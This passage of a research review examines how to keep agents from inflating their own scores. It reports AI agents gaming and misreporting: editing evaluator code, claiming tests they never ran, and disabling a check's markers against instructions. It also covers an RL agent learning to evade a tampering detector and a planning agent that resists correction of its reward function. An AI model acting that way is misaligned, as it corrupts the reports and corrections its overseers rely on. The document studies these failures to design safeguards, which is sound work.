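The stronger model helped. It accepted only four of the ten harmful changes it saw, but it also rejected three of the eight useful ones. It once approved a new section listing benefits because the change looked clean and helpful, and sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups because it suspected they contained broken links.

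Park and Choi argue that the judge lacked information, not ability. It could read the page and estimate its size, but it could not determine from the page how strongly visitors would react to the wording or the size. Similarly, eBay could not have learned what its advertisements contributed just by reading them.

To test this explanation, Park and Choi ran a second task in which the site had to meet five visible requirements, such as containing a form and having between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge made no mistakes when it could find the answer in the work itself. The agent's own claims were still no help, since half of the changes accepted based on them did nothing to meet the requirements.

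Other research supports part of this distinction. Park and Choi cite EvilGenie, a 2025 benchmark in which a language model was very good at spotting reward hacking in code, and hidden tests added little. But they also cite a 2026 study by Advani of agents that declared success after failing. No combination of the study's five judges and five prompts reliably caught these false claims, even though a program could check the true outcome. Having evidence available may not be enough if the judge doesn't see or use it.

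Outside verification helped mainly by blocking bad changes, not by giving the agent better information. When Park and Choi told the agent only whether each change had passed, without any figures, final sign-ups averaged 110 instead of 113.

#### How far to trust the result

The study is a small pilot, and the researchers call their manuscript a preliminary draft. With only three runs per evaluator, the evaluators could easily have ranked differently on final sign-ups. The zero in the table is true by definition, because an evaluator that accepts only increases in sign-ups can't accept a decrease. The useful findings are how often the other two evaluators were wrong, and that the stronger model made no mistakes when it could see what counted as success.

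Park and Choi also revised their main definition of a mistake. Their original plan counted an accepted change as a mistake only if it had exactly no effect. By that definition, no evaluator made a mistake on the website task, because every unhelpful change they accepted had reduced sign-ups. Counting reductions as mistakes is clearly more sensible, and they disclose the revision, but they made it after registering the plan.

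Park and Choi also designed the simulator themselves, which is a further concern. If its simulated visitors had liked testimonials, the agent would have looked like a better judge of its own work. They defend the design by citing large experiments on real websites, where by some reports about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible had no effect or made things worse. Those experiments support the general pattern but not the particular error rates.

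The outside measure, a simulator, was also flawed. In one run, the agent removed the step in which visitors confirm their email address, and sign-ups rose. The simulator counted this as progress. The language-model judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts, and a real business might have agreed.

The idea for the experiment came from a real web service that an agent had run for about six weeks. The agent approved its own work whenever it produced a new way of analysing the situation, and it approved all 57 cycles it evaluated. Meanwhile, visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the stagnation, but wrote it up as another piece of analysis and approved that too. When its operators began to judge it by outcomes from outside the loop, it started to release changes. This is a single case without a comparison group, so something else may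 have caused the shift.

### Agents that can edit the scoring code

Park and Choi's agent could only make claims about its score. Programming agents often have more direct control, because the code that measures their success may be in the same folder as the code they are asked to improve. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how often agents interfere with that code.

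The agents had to improve a machine-learning model for one of three tasks: predicting credit risk, recognising images, or classifying text as positive or negative. They could edit the files in their workspace, including the program that reported the result. The benchmark logged every change and recorded which data files the training program read. In the protected settings, it also calculated the true score from clean copies that the agents couldn't edit.

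It looked for two kinds of cheating. An agent could tamper with the evaluator so that it reported a false score, or it could leak test data into training. Leakage leaves the scoring program intact but makes the score meaningless, because the model has already seen the test data.

Atinafu and Cohen began with scripted attacks that tried both evaluator tampering and test-data leakage every time. Without protection, both methods always succeeded. Scoring with a clean copy of the evaluator stopped only the tampering, and blocking access to the test data stopped only the leakage. Using the two protections together stopped both.

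Language models were then told to improve the score, without a script or any suggestion to cheat. The agents altered the evaluation in half of their runs and never tried to read the test data during training. When they could edit the evaluator, reported scores were often well above the true ones. When it was locked, none of the alterations affected the official score, but the runs took about 25 to 31 percent longer. Part of the extra time came from the agents' own behaviour, since the lock added only about 2 percent to runs in which the agent changed nothing.

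The 50 percent figure needs some caution. Atinafu and Cohen count any edit to the evaluation as an attempt, whatever the reason for it, and they tested two small, dated models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a version of Qwen (7 billion). A weak model told to improve a number may edit the file that prints it without understanding what the file is for. The rate was also the same for both models, each of which ran in two types of agent. One type may have edited the evaluator nearly every time and the other hardly ever, so the average may mostly reflect how the researchers set up the agents. They also warn against treating the rate as typical of language models.

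In their benchmark, Atinafu and Cohen label a discrepancy between the reported and true scores inconclusive unless the logs also show interference, because the scores sometimes disagreed even when the agent changed nothing. This happened 7 times out of 120 with TinyLlama and 4 times out of 120 with Qwen. However, the logs can miss files that an agent reads through a separate program.

#### A self-improving agent that disabled a check

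The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, resembles Eurisko more closely. This coding agent rewrites its own code, tests each new version on programming problems, and keeps an archive of versions from which it creates more. The agent's language model stays fixed, but the code that tells it how to work and which tools to use can change. The share of problems it solved on SWE-bench, a standard benchmark designed by other people, rose from 20 to 50 percent, so the agent made real progress.

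Some versions of the agent claimed to have run tests that they had never run, and produced a false record of the tests passing. The agent later read that record and took it as proof that its code worked.

The researchers then asked the system to fix the problem and scored new versions on how rarely they made such false claims. Some versions improved, but one got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. The check could no longer detect the false claims that this version was still making.

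Like H59, this version could raise its score without understanding what it was doing. The researchers caught the trick by examining the recorded changes. This single reported case shows that such a system can disable a check, but not how often this happens.

### When Claude rates Claude's share of the research

Language models now also help measure how much AI contributes to a company's research. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one of three measurements meant to inform the public, alongside figures on the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power.

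The index draws on internal work records, including Slack messages, and places the work on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

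Anthropic rated 26 percent of its AI R&D work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at a level where AI either collaborates or leads, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the difficulties the company acknowledges include the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

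None of this is evidence that the figure is inflated. Anthropic presents the index as information for the public, not as a reward for Claude, so the link between score and reward that drove inflation in Africa and Ting's experiment may be absent. Claude might favour work by other copies of itself, or it might be too modest and credit the person who wrote the instruction. Anthropic's interests are also mixed, since a high figure could impress investors but also strengthen the case for regulation.

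Small errors could still matter, because the line between AL3 and AL4 depends on judgement. If exactly 90 percent of the work is at AL3 or AL4, and the rating model's only mistake is to rate a tenth of the AL3 work as AL4, then a reported AL4 share of 26 percent would mean a true share of about 19 percent. If the model instead rated a tenth of the AL4 work as AL3, the true share would be about 29 percent.

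The rise since February is harder to explain by upward rating error. If the rating model had made the same error in February, that month's figure could have stayed below 1 percent only if less than a tenth of the work was at AL3. This assumes that the error stayed the same, which may not be true if the rating model changed between the two dates or if Claude came to write more of the records being rated.

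Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure what the company would lose without Claude. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, and people would otherwise have done 20 of those 26 a few days later. Without Claude, the company would lose six tasks and some time. The loss could be large if those six included an important discovery and small if they were routine tests, but Claude's share of tasks led would be 26% in both cases.

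#### What outside evaluators have seen so far

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since examined a related question: whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. It spent about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the speedup came from AI's help.

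The estimate is consistent with Claude doing a growing share of the work, but it can't confirm the 26 percent figure. Research could speed up because Claude leads a quarter of the tasks, or because it helps people with nearly all of them. METR also cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks, which are harder to define and grade.

Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially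 sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

The index needs a more direct check, which Anthropic could provide through a plan it has announced to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems and data. They would monitor measurements such as this one. They could rate a random sample of the work records without seeing Claude's ratings, then compare the two sets of ratings. They could also have another company's model rate the records, which would show whether Claude gives unusually high ratings to work by Claude models.

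## Does separating measurement from goal pursuit prevent inflation?

If outside evaluators rated Anthropic's work records, Claude would no longer produce the rating, but the rating still wouldn't be fully independent, because Anthropic would supply the records and Claude may have written some of them. How well a measurement is separated from the agent depends on who produces the score, who can change the evidence behind it, and what people do with the score.

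### Three degrees of separation

The mildest form of separation is to record a score without rewarding it. This doesn't make the score accurate, as the overconfident models in Africa and Ting's Honest condition showed.

A designer can also have someone other than the agent produce the score. This provides the outside correction that self-scoring lacks, if the evaluator has good information and no reason to flatter the agent. In the strictest form, the agent cannot influence the evaluator or its evidence, so it cannot manipulate the measurement.

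| Arrangement | Condition it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rewards the score | Coupling | Overconfidence, or a reward that arrives by another route |
| Somebody else produces the score | Lack of outside correction | The agent influences the evaluator or the evidence |
| The agent can't alter the evaluator or the evidence | Influence over the measurement | The agent games a flawed measure |

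Keeping a score unrewarded is difficult because the choice of which model to release can reward it even if training doesn't. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model on accurate outside grades and also asks each version to grade itself. Nine versions give themselves 0.7 on average and one gives itself 0.9, although all ten are equally good. If the company releases the version with the highest self-grade, it rewards inflation. A model that knew how the company chose would also have a motive to inflate its self-grade, and Africa and Ting did not test that motive.

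The company could avoid the problem by keeping self-grades out of every decision about which models to release, copy or fund. The grades could still help engineers find weaknesses. But a score that affects no such decision can't help allocate resources, which is the main purpose of an attention module's score. A system that uses a score to set budgets therefore needs one of the stricter forms of separation.

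### Auditors whose clients chose them

The best field evidence on human evaluators comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to send the state regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times and measures what the plant releases into the air and water. Plants used to choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client, and one with a reputation for leniency could expect more work.

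Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator. In their trial of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, about half, chosen at random, came under new rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000, which was probably less than a proper audit cost.

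Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these repeats. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

At plants under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of readings for particulate matter, the soot and dust from boilers, met the legal limit, but 59 percent of independent readings exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the independent ones. The auditors had apparently invented passing figures that would look real.

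Across all pollutants, the old audits showed plants meeting the limits about 29 percentage points more often than the independent measurements did. The new rules reduced that gap to roughly 5 points. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. The limit for that measure was 30 milligrams per litre, and plants whose waste water received no further treatment averaged 191. The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few plants with extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and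 0.14 standard deviations.

The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator reserved severe penalties mostly for extreme violations. It threatened to close plants, ordered them closed or cut off their utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants thus changed their behaviour mainly where accurate reports were likely to have serious consequences.

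#### Which change made the difference?

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from separation, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. Random assignment and central payment made auditors less dependent on the plants, while repeat measurements made false readings easier to catch. When accuracy began to affect pay in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This suggests the bonus mattered too, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't randomise the bonus separately.

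Each change probably depended on the others to work. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks could still invent the readings, and one who faces checks but needs the plant's business could still profit from being lenient. Outside evaluators also produced the scores under the old rules, and those scores were badly inflated, so using an outside evaluator is not enough by itself.

Evaluators of AI companies can face a similar dependence. METR, for example, relied on Anthropic for access to Anthropic's data. An evaluator that hopes for access next year has some reason to avoid offending the company, though this doesn't show that METR softened its conclusions. Paying evaluators from a common fund would reduce their financial dependence, but the company would still control access.

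#### Who checks the checkers?

The colleges that repeated the readings could have been dishonest too, and Duflo and colleagues warn that they might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period. The same colleges took most of the measurements in the final pollution survey. The comparison between the two groups of plants would be misleading if the colleges favoured plants under the new rules, but not if they underreported pollution by the same amount everywhere.

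Each layer of checking can be smaller than the one below it. If auditors take 1,000 readings and a college repeats 200, another laboratory might repeat 20 of those. But the checking has to end somewhere, preferably with people who gain nothing from a particular answer or with a result that others can observe for themselves. Otherwise, another layer only adds another evaluator who may need checking.

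The regulator later adopted much of the scheme. According to 3ie (2019), which supports impact evaluations and backed this one, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the trial with prompting the reform.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

The Gujarat reforms tried to make evaluators independent. Another approach is to change the training so that an agent gains nothing from corrupting its score, even if it can. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) does this with agents that learn from a supervisor's approval. The supervisor rates how good an action would be, including its long-term effects, and training treats each step separately.

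In ordinary training, the supervisor rates the action the agent carried out. If that action corrupts the rating, the agent never learns what the supervisor thought of it. Decoupled approval draws two actions at each step, independently from the same probability distribution. The agent carries out one of them, and the supervisor rates the other. Training then adjusts how likely the agent is to choose the rated action.

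Suppose a robot can either sweep the floor or turn a dial that adds 10 points to any rating given during that step. The supervisor's true rating is 1 for sweeping and 0 for turning the dial.

| Robot's action | Action the supervisor rates | True rating | Recorded rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps | Sweeping | 1 | 1 |
| Sweeps | Turning the dial | 0 | 0 |
| Turns the dial | Sweeping | 1 | 11 |
| Turns the dial | Turning the dial | 0 | 10 |

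In ordinary training, each rating is for the action the robot has just taken. Sweeping earns 1 and turning the dial earns 10, so the robot learns to turn the dial. Under decoupled approval, all four combinations of action taken and action rated occur. If the robot chooses each action half the time, recorded ratings average 6 for sweeping and 5 for turning the dial. Sweeping leads by 1 point, as it does in the supervisor's true ratings.

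Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. A corruption that adds the same amount whichever action the supervisor is rating does not change the average direction of training. Individual steps can still push training in the wrong direction. If the robot turns the dial while the supervisor happens to be rating that action, the recorded 10 makes the robot more likely to turn it again until enough other steps cancel this out.

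#### When the dial favours itself

The proof fails if an action raises only its own rating. Suppose turning the dial now adds 10 points to the dial's rating and nothing to sweeping's. If the robot turns it half the time, the dial's recorded rating averages 5, which is higher than sweeping's rating of 1. If the robot turns it 5 percent of the time, the dial averages 0.5 and sweeping still rates higher.

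In this example, training makes turning the dial rarer below a threshold of 10 percent and more common above it. Uesato and colleagues suggest that decoupled approval may still work in such cases if these actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to later work. Starting with an agent that seldom tampers would therefore be safer than trying to reform one that often does.

A language model that grades its own summaries is an extreme case. The grade is part of the action, so a summary with a false grade of 1 has a high rating wherever it appears. Sampling a second summary and using the model's grade for that one wouldn't help. Decoupled approval needs an approver other than the model, and its proof assumes the approver judges correctly.

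#### What happened in the experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated room where an agent collected apples. Small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. The agent read its reward from the distance between two blocks, which it could push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the value the agent observed ever differed from the true value by more than 10.

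| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards beyond the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent was probably accidental. Decoupled approval matched that rate, and a second version using a different learning algorithm reduced tampering from 26 to 12 percent. Most of the improvement over ordinary learning came from rating one step at a time, which gave the agent no reason to look for the blocks. Decoupling then reduced tampering when the agent came across them while collecting apples.

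The detector shows that relying on a guard is dangerous if the agent can learn to evade it. It caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without setting off the alarm that would have ended the episode.

These results are averages of only two training runs per method, and the approval came from another network that had already learned the task from true rewards. Human supervisors would make mistakes and would have to rate actions whose consequences they never saw. MONA, which also trains an agent one step at a time, depends on human judgement in a similar way.

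### Judging the future by the present reward function

Training one step at a time limits the plans an agent can learn without human help. Everitt and colleagues analyse a design for agents that plan far ahead. They trace the design to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent predicts where each plan would lead, then scores those future situations with its current reward function. It would give a low score to a plan that installs a more generous function but leaves the task undone, because it would not use the new function to score the plan. This design turns Yudkowsky's argument about comparing futures by current goals into a rule for building agents.

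Their example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks. The user will correct the reward function if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on switches that change whether rocks and diamonds earn or lose a point.

| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
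|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes both objects earn a point | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present function and plans around later changes | Avoids the user and the switches | Rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches | Diamonds |

The agent that plans around later changes doesn't inflate its reward, but it resists correction. It foresees that after correction it would stop collecting rocks, which would be a loss under its current reward function. The agent that ignores later changes plans as if it would always want rocks, so it has no reason to avoid the user. Once the user has corrected its reward function, it plans to collect diamonds.

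An agent that is indifferent to changes in its reward function also won't protect the function from accidents or intruders. Everitt and colleagues say the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

#### What has to be true

The argument for the indifferent agent requires the reward function to affect the world only through the agent's own actions. This condition fails if others can inspect the function, because the agent might then change it to convince a potential partner that it would cooperate. The argument also requires the function to score the state of the world and not its own future contents. A function that gave points for having a generous reward function would make tampering worthwhile even when judged by the current one.

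The agent that plans around changes also requires the assumption that the reward function gives it no new information about how the world works. Otherwise it might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

Even then, the agent might feed the function false input without changing the function itself. The cleaning robot could still put a photograph of a clean floor over its camera. Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's proposal to base reward on what the agent believes about the world rather than on what its camera shows. A robot that remembers putting up the photograph should still believe that the floor is dirty. But this proposal requires a reward function that can read the robot's beliefs correctly.

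The design is hard to apply to most language models, which have no explicit reward function to use when choosing an answer. Everitt and colleagues left it to later work to turn their principles into practical algorithms and test them. The apple experiment, by a group that included several of the same researchers, tested decoupled approval instead.

### Can a designer seal off the goal system?

The simplest approach is to forbid a program to edit certain parts of its own code, as Lenat did with Eurisko's protected layer. Yudkowsky accepts that sealing off a goal system can work early in an AI's development, but he doesn't expect it to hold once the AI can redesign itself. Suppose an AI can't edit the file containing its reward function but can write a new AI. It could give the new AI a different reward function and hand over its work, leaving the protected file intact but irrelevant.

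A designer could forbid the AI from building successors, but would then have to define "successor". This is hard because a small program that schedules the AI's tasks might start as an ordinary tool and later make most of the AI's decisions. Everitt and colleagues also doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences, so they try to remove the agent's reason to tamper with it.

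Yudkowsky would likewise prefer an AI that wants to keep its goals intact. The rock-collecting agent shows the risk, because an agent that protects its goals will also protect a mistake in them. His AI would need a reason to accept correction. For instance, it could treat its programmers' statements as evidence about what its goals should be.

This objection applies to systems more capable than those in the experiments described so far. For a weak agent, a locked scoring program can work very well, as it did in Atinafu and Cohen's benchmark. A lock is also easy to test and requires no theory of the agent's goals. It makes sense to use one while it works, but its success against today's agents is poor evidence that it will hold against agents that are much better at programming.

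### A self-improving agent and its hidden grade

A recent experiment with an agent that rewrites itself hid the deciding grade from the agent doing the task. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built at the company Weco AI. In its inner loop, a research agent works on a task such as training a model to make predictions. It sees a public score for each attempt, then submits one solution. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code.

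The system keeps a rewrite only if the new version's solutions do better on private data that the inner agent never sees. If one version's solutions score 0.90 on the public data and 0.60 on the private data, and another's score 0.80 and 0.70, the system keeps the second. An agent that exploits quirks of the public score therefore gains nothing unless the exploit also works on the private data.

Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The average private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. On four benchmarks not used in the selection, the final version matched or beat the human-built agent. This makes it unlikely that the higher grade was only inflation.

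#### Measuring reward hacking on 38 pairs

Srikanth and colleagues then tested for reward hacking on a kind of task that the loop had not used. The agents had to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips, and could see how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers later put the kernels into training programs for three kinds of neural network, which gave 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program, and measured how much of the speedup remained.

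A pair counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2 percent faster by itself but kept less than half of that speedup in the training program or crashed there. The starting agent did this on 21 of 38 pairs (55 percent), the version from step 47 on 15 (39 percent), and the final version, from step 85, on 12 (32 percent). The human-built agent's rate was also 39 percent, so the final version did this on only three fewer pairs, a difference that could be chance.

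The test identifies kernels whose measured speedup was misleading, whatever the reason. An agent would fail if it had found a trick in the timing test, but also if it had honestly written a fast kernel and not foreseen how it would behave in a larger program. The decline could therefore mean that later versions exploited the measure less, wrote more reliable code, or both.

#### Why the cause is unclear

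Srikanth and colleagues say their results don't show which rewrites reduced the hacking. One candidate is an instruction that the final version adds whenever it asks its language model for code. It tells the model that private data will decide the score and that it should prefer robust solutions. If this instruction caused most of the reduction, a designer could add it to an ordinary agent without any outer loop. A new rule penalising suspiciously high scores is an unlikely cause, because it never changed the agent's choice when the researchers replayed it on held-out runs.

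The hidden grade may have favoured such changes, but the study has no comparison that would show this. A direct test would be to run the loop many times, selecting rewrites by the private score in half of the runs and by the public score in the other half. If reward hacking fell only in the runs with private selection, the separation would be the likely cause. This would take a lot of computation, because a single run evaluated up to 100 versions of the agent on a whole set of tasks.

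The separation was also incomplete. One task's private scoring program had a fault that made every test case fail if any one of them crashed. The final version of the agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch was a real repair, and Srikanth and colleagues note that the system didn't exploit the fault. But it also shows that rewriting the agent could change how the private scoring worked, even though the test data was hidden.

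Selection can inflate even a grade that nobody manipulates. If 100 equally good versions had a true grade of 0.70 and random errors typically moved each measured grade by about 0.02, the best measured grade would be around 0.75. A system that keeps the highest grade would record luck as progress. The results on other benchmarks suggest that luck isn't the full explanation in this case, but Srikanth and colleagues warn that one lucky grade can misdirect the later search.

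### What an independent evaluator can still get wrong

Separating measurement from goal pursuit protects the measurement from the agent, but the measurement can still be the wrong one. If an honest outsider judged the theorem-proving program's attention module by the share of successes it had flagged, the module would still score 100 percent by flagging every fact.

Agents can also still game a measurement that someone else takes. In Gujarat, plants knew in advance when the auditors would visit, so a plant could run its pollution controls that day and switch them off afterwards. Random assignment wouldn't prevent this, because even an honest auditor would record a low reading. The colleges' unannounced visits were a better safeguard because they changed both who took the measurement and when.

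An outside evaluator must also know enough to judge the work. A laboratory can measure smoke without understanding how a factory runs, but only other specialists may be able to tell whether research was important, and they may be competing for the same money. The competitors could then judge each other under an impartial rule, so that nothing an agent reports can change its own share.

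## Is it enough to leave out an agent's evaluation of itself?

Competitors may be the only ones who can judge specialised work, but they can still rate each other unfairly when self-ratings are excluded. Suppose three modules, A, B and C, rate each other but not themselves, and receive computing time in proportion to their ratings. If every module gives the other two a 5, each receives 10 of the 30 points and a third of the time. If A instead gives B and C a 0, they receive 5 points each while A still receives 10, so A gets half of the time.

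A's ratings of the others affect its own share because they change the total. Under an impartial rule, nothing an agent reports can change its own share or chance of selection. One such rule has each module divide a third of the time between the other two. A's own time then comes only from B and C, however A divides its third.

But this rule gives the wrong shares even when all the ratings agree. Suppose all three modules rate A's contribution at 50 percent, B's at 30 percent and C's at 20 percent. A divides its third between B and C in the ratio 3 to 2, B divides its third between A and C in the ratio 5 to 2, and C divides its third between A and B in the ratio 5 to 3. A ends up with 44.6 percent, B with 32.5 percent and C with 22.9 percent. No module could get more than two thirds, even if it had done all the work.

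### Dividing a result among those who produced it

In *Impartial division of a dollar*, De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008) looked for impartial rules without this fault for cases such as business partners sharing a year's profit. Each partner reports only how the others' shares should compare, for example that B deserves one and a half times as much as C. If some division agrees with everyone's reports, the rule must choose it.

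For three agents, they prove that only one rule meets both requirements. It sets A's share at

1/(1 + *b* + *c*),

where *b* is how much B deserves for every unit A deserves, according to C, and *c* is how much C deserves for every unit A deserves, according to B. In the example, *b* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4, so A gets half. The same formula gives B 30 percent and C 20 percent.

When the agents disagree, however, these shares add up to less than the whole. Suppose A says that B deserves ten times as much as C, B says that C deserves ten times as much as A, and C says that A deserves ten times as much as B. Each then gets 9 percent, and the other 73 percent goes to nobody. Dividing the remainder equally would make the rule partial again, because A's report affects how much remains.

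With four or more agents, a rule can divide the whole total. De Clippel and colleagues split it into as many equal parts as there are agents. For A's part, the rule uses only the other agents' reports to give shares to B, C and D, and A gets whatever is left. The other parts are divided the same way, each with a different agent taking the remainder. A can't enlarge its remainder, because its opinion doesn't count there, and its shares of the other parts depend only on what others report. The method needs a fourth agent because, with only three, ignoring A's opinion would leave nobody to compare B with C.

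These rules remove A's reason to lie but give it no reason to rate the others carefully, since it gets the same share whether it studies their work or guesses. They also assume that A cares only about its share in the current round. If low ratings reduce B's share so much that the system deletes B, A may face less competition later.

### Choosing a winner from among the voters

Sometimes a system can't divide a resource and must choose one module to run or one answer to publish. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, studied groups in which each member nominates one other member. Choosing the member with the most nominations is not impartial, because a member's own nomination can affect whether that member wins. Suppose that in a group of eight, A and B each have three nominations from the other six members, and B has nominated C. A thinks B is the best. If A nominates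 B, B wins by four to three, but if A nominates C, A and B tie, and A may win the tie-break.

One impartial alternative is to name a default winner in advance and ignore that member's vote. Anybody else wins by getting more than half of the votes that count, and if nobody does, the default winner gets the prize. Members can't vote for themselves, so they can't create their own majority. They also can't win by denying a rival a majority, because the prize would then go to the default winner.

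This gives one member a large advantage. Under this rule, known as *majority with default*, the winner can trail the favourite by a number of nominations up to about half the size of the group, according to *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* (2022). Holzman and Moulin reduce the advantage by dividing the group into districts, such as the fields of research in a scientific prize. A member who wins a majority of their own district becomes a finalist, and the non-finalists decide between the finalists. The default winner can also win as a finalist, but wins by default only if no district produces a finalist. This should be rare if there are many districts and people tend to nominate colleagues in their own field.

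Some such oddity is unavoidable. Holzman and Moulin prove that every impartial rule of this kind must sometimes either give the prize to someone nobody nominated or refuse it to someone everybody else nominated. They also prove that an impartial rule can't treat ballots anonymously unless it always picks the same winner. This is because my vote can't affect whether I win, so if the rule treats all votes alike, no vote can affect whether anyone wins.

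#### Why the rule needs chance

In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) let each agent nominate as many others as it likes. The goal is to select a fixed number of agents with the highest combined total of nominations. They prove that no impartial rule without randomness can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible total, however small.

The proof is short for three agents, two of whom the rule must select. When nobody nominates anybody, the rule leaves out one agent, say C. Now suppose that A and B may each nominate C, and that there are no other nominations. This gives four cases: neither nominates C, only A does, only B does, or both do. The rule leaves out C in the first case but must select C in the other three, where C is the only agent with any nominations. A's vote can't affect A's own selection, so for any two cases that differ only in A's vote, the rule selects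 A in both or in neither. It therefore selects A in an even number of cases, and the same is true of B. Adding C's three selections gives an odd total, which is a contradiction because selecting two agents in each of four cases gives a total of eight.

Alon and colleagues get around this with a random rule. They assign each agent to one of two teams by tossing a coin, and select agents from each team using only nominations from the other team. In the following example, the rule must select two of six agents.

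| Agent | Team | Nominated by | Nominations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | D, E | 2 |
| B | Red | A, C, D | 1 |
| C | Red | Nobody | 0 |
| D | Blue | Nobody | 0 |
| E | Blue | B, C | 2 |
| F | Blue | Nobody | 0 |

The rule selects A and E, which have four nominations between them. B and E would have had five, but two of B's three supporters happened to be on B's own team, so their votes didn't count. A can't improve its chances by changing its vote, because its votes for other Red agents don't count and its votes for Blue agents affect only which Blue agent wins.

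Averaged over the coin tosses, the selected agents have at least a quarter of the nominations of the best possible selection. For a single winner, another coin toss decides which team the winner comes from. The favourite is on that team half of the time, and on average half of its supporters are on the other team, which gives a quarter. For larger numbers of winners, Alon and colleagues use more than two teams, so that fewer nominations fall within a team and go uncounted. As the number of winners grows, this version's guarantee approaches the number of nominations of the best possible selection.

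#### Better guarantees and new uses

*Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) describes how later work improved the guarantee for a single winner. An earlier rule by Fischer and Klimm puts the agents in random order and keeps a provisional winner. Each new agent replaces the provisional winner if it has more nominations from the agents before it, not counting any from the provisional winner. An agent's nominations therefore count only once the agent can no longer win. This guarantees half of the favourite's nominations, the most any impartial rule can guarantee. If each agent nominates exactly one other, the guarantee rises to two thirds, and a newer rule does very slightly better.

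Cembrano and colleagues add a prediction of the favourite from a source outside the vote, such as another language model. Their rule puts the predicted favourite last in the order, so it can receive every vote. When each agent makes one nomination, the predicted agent always wins if it is the favourite, and the rule still guarantees half of the favourite's nominations if the prediction is wrong.

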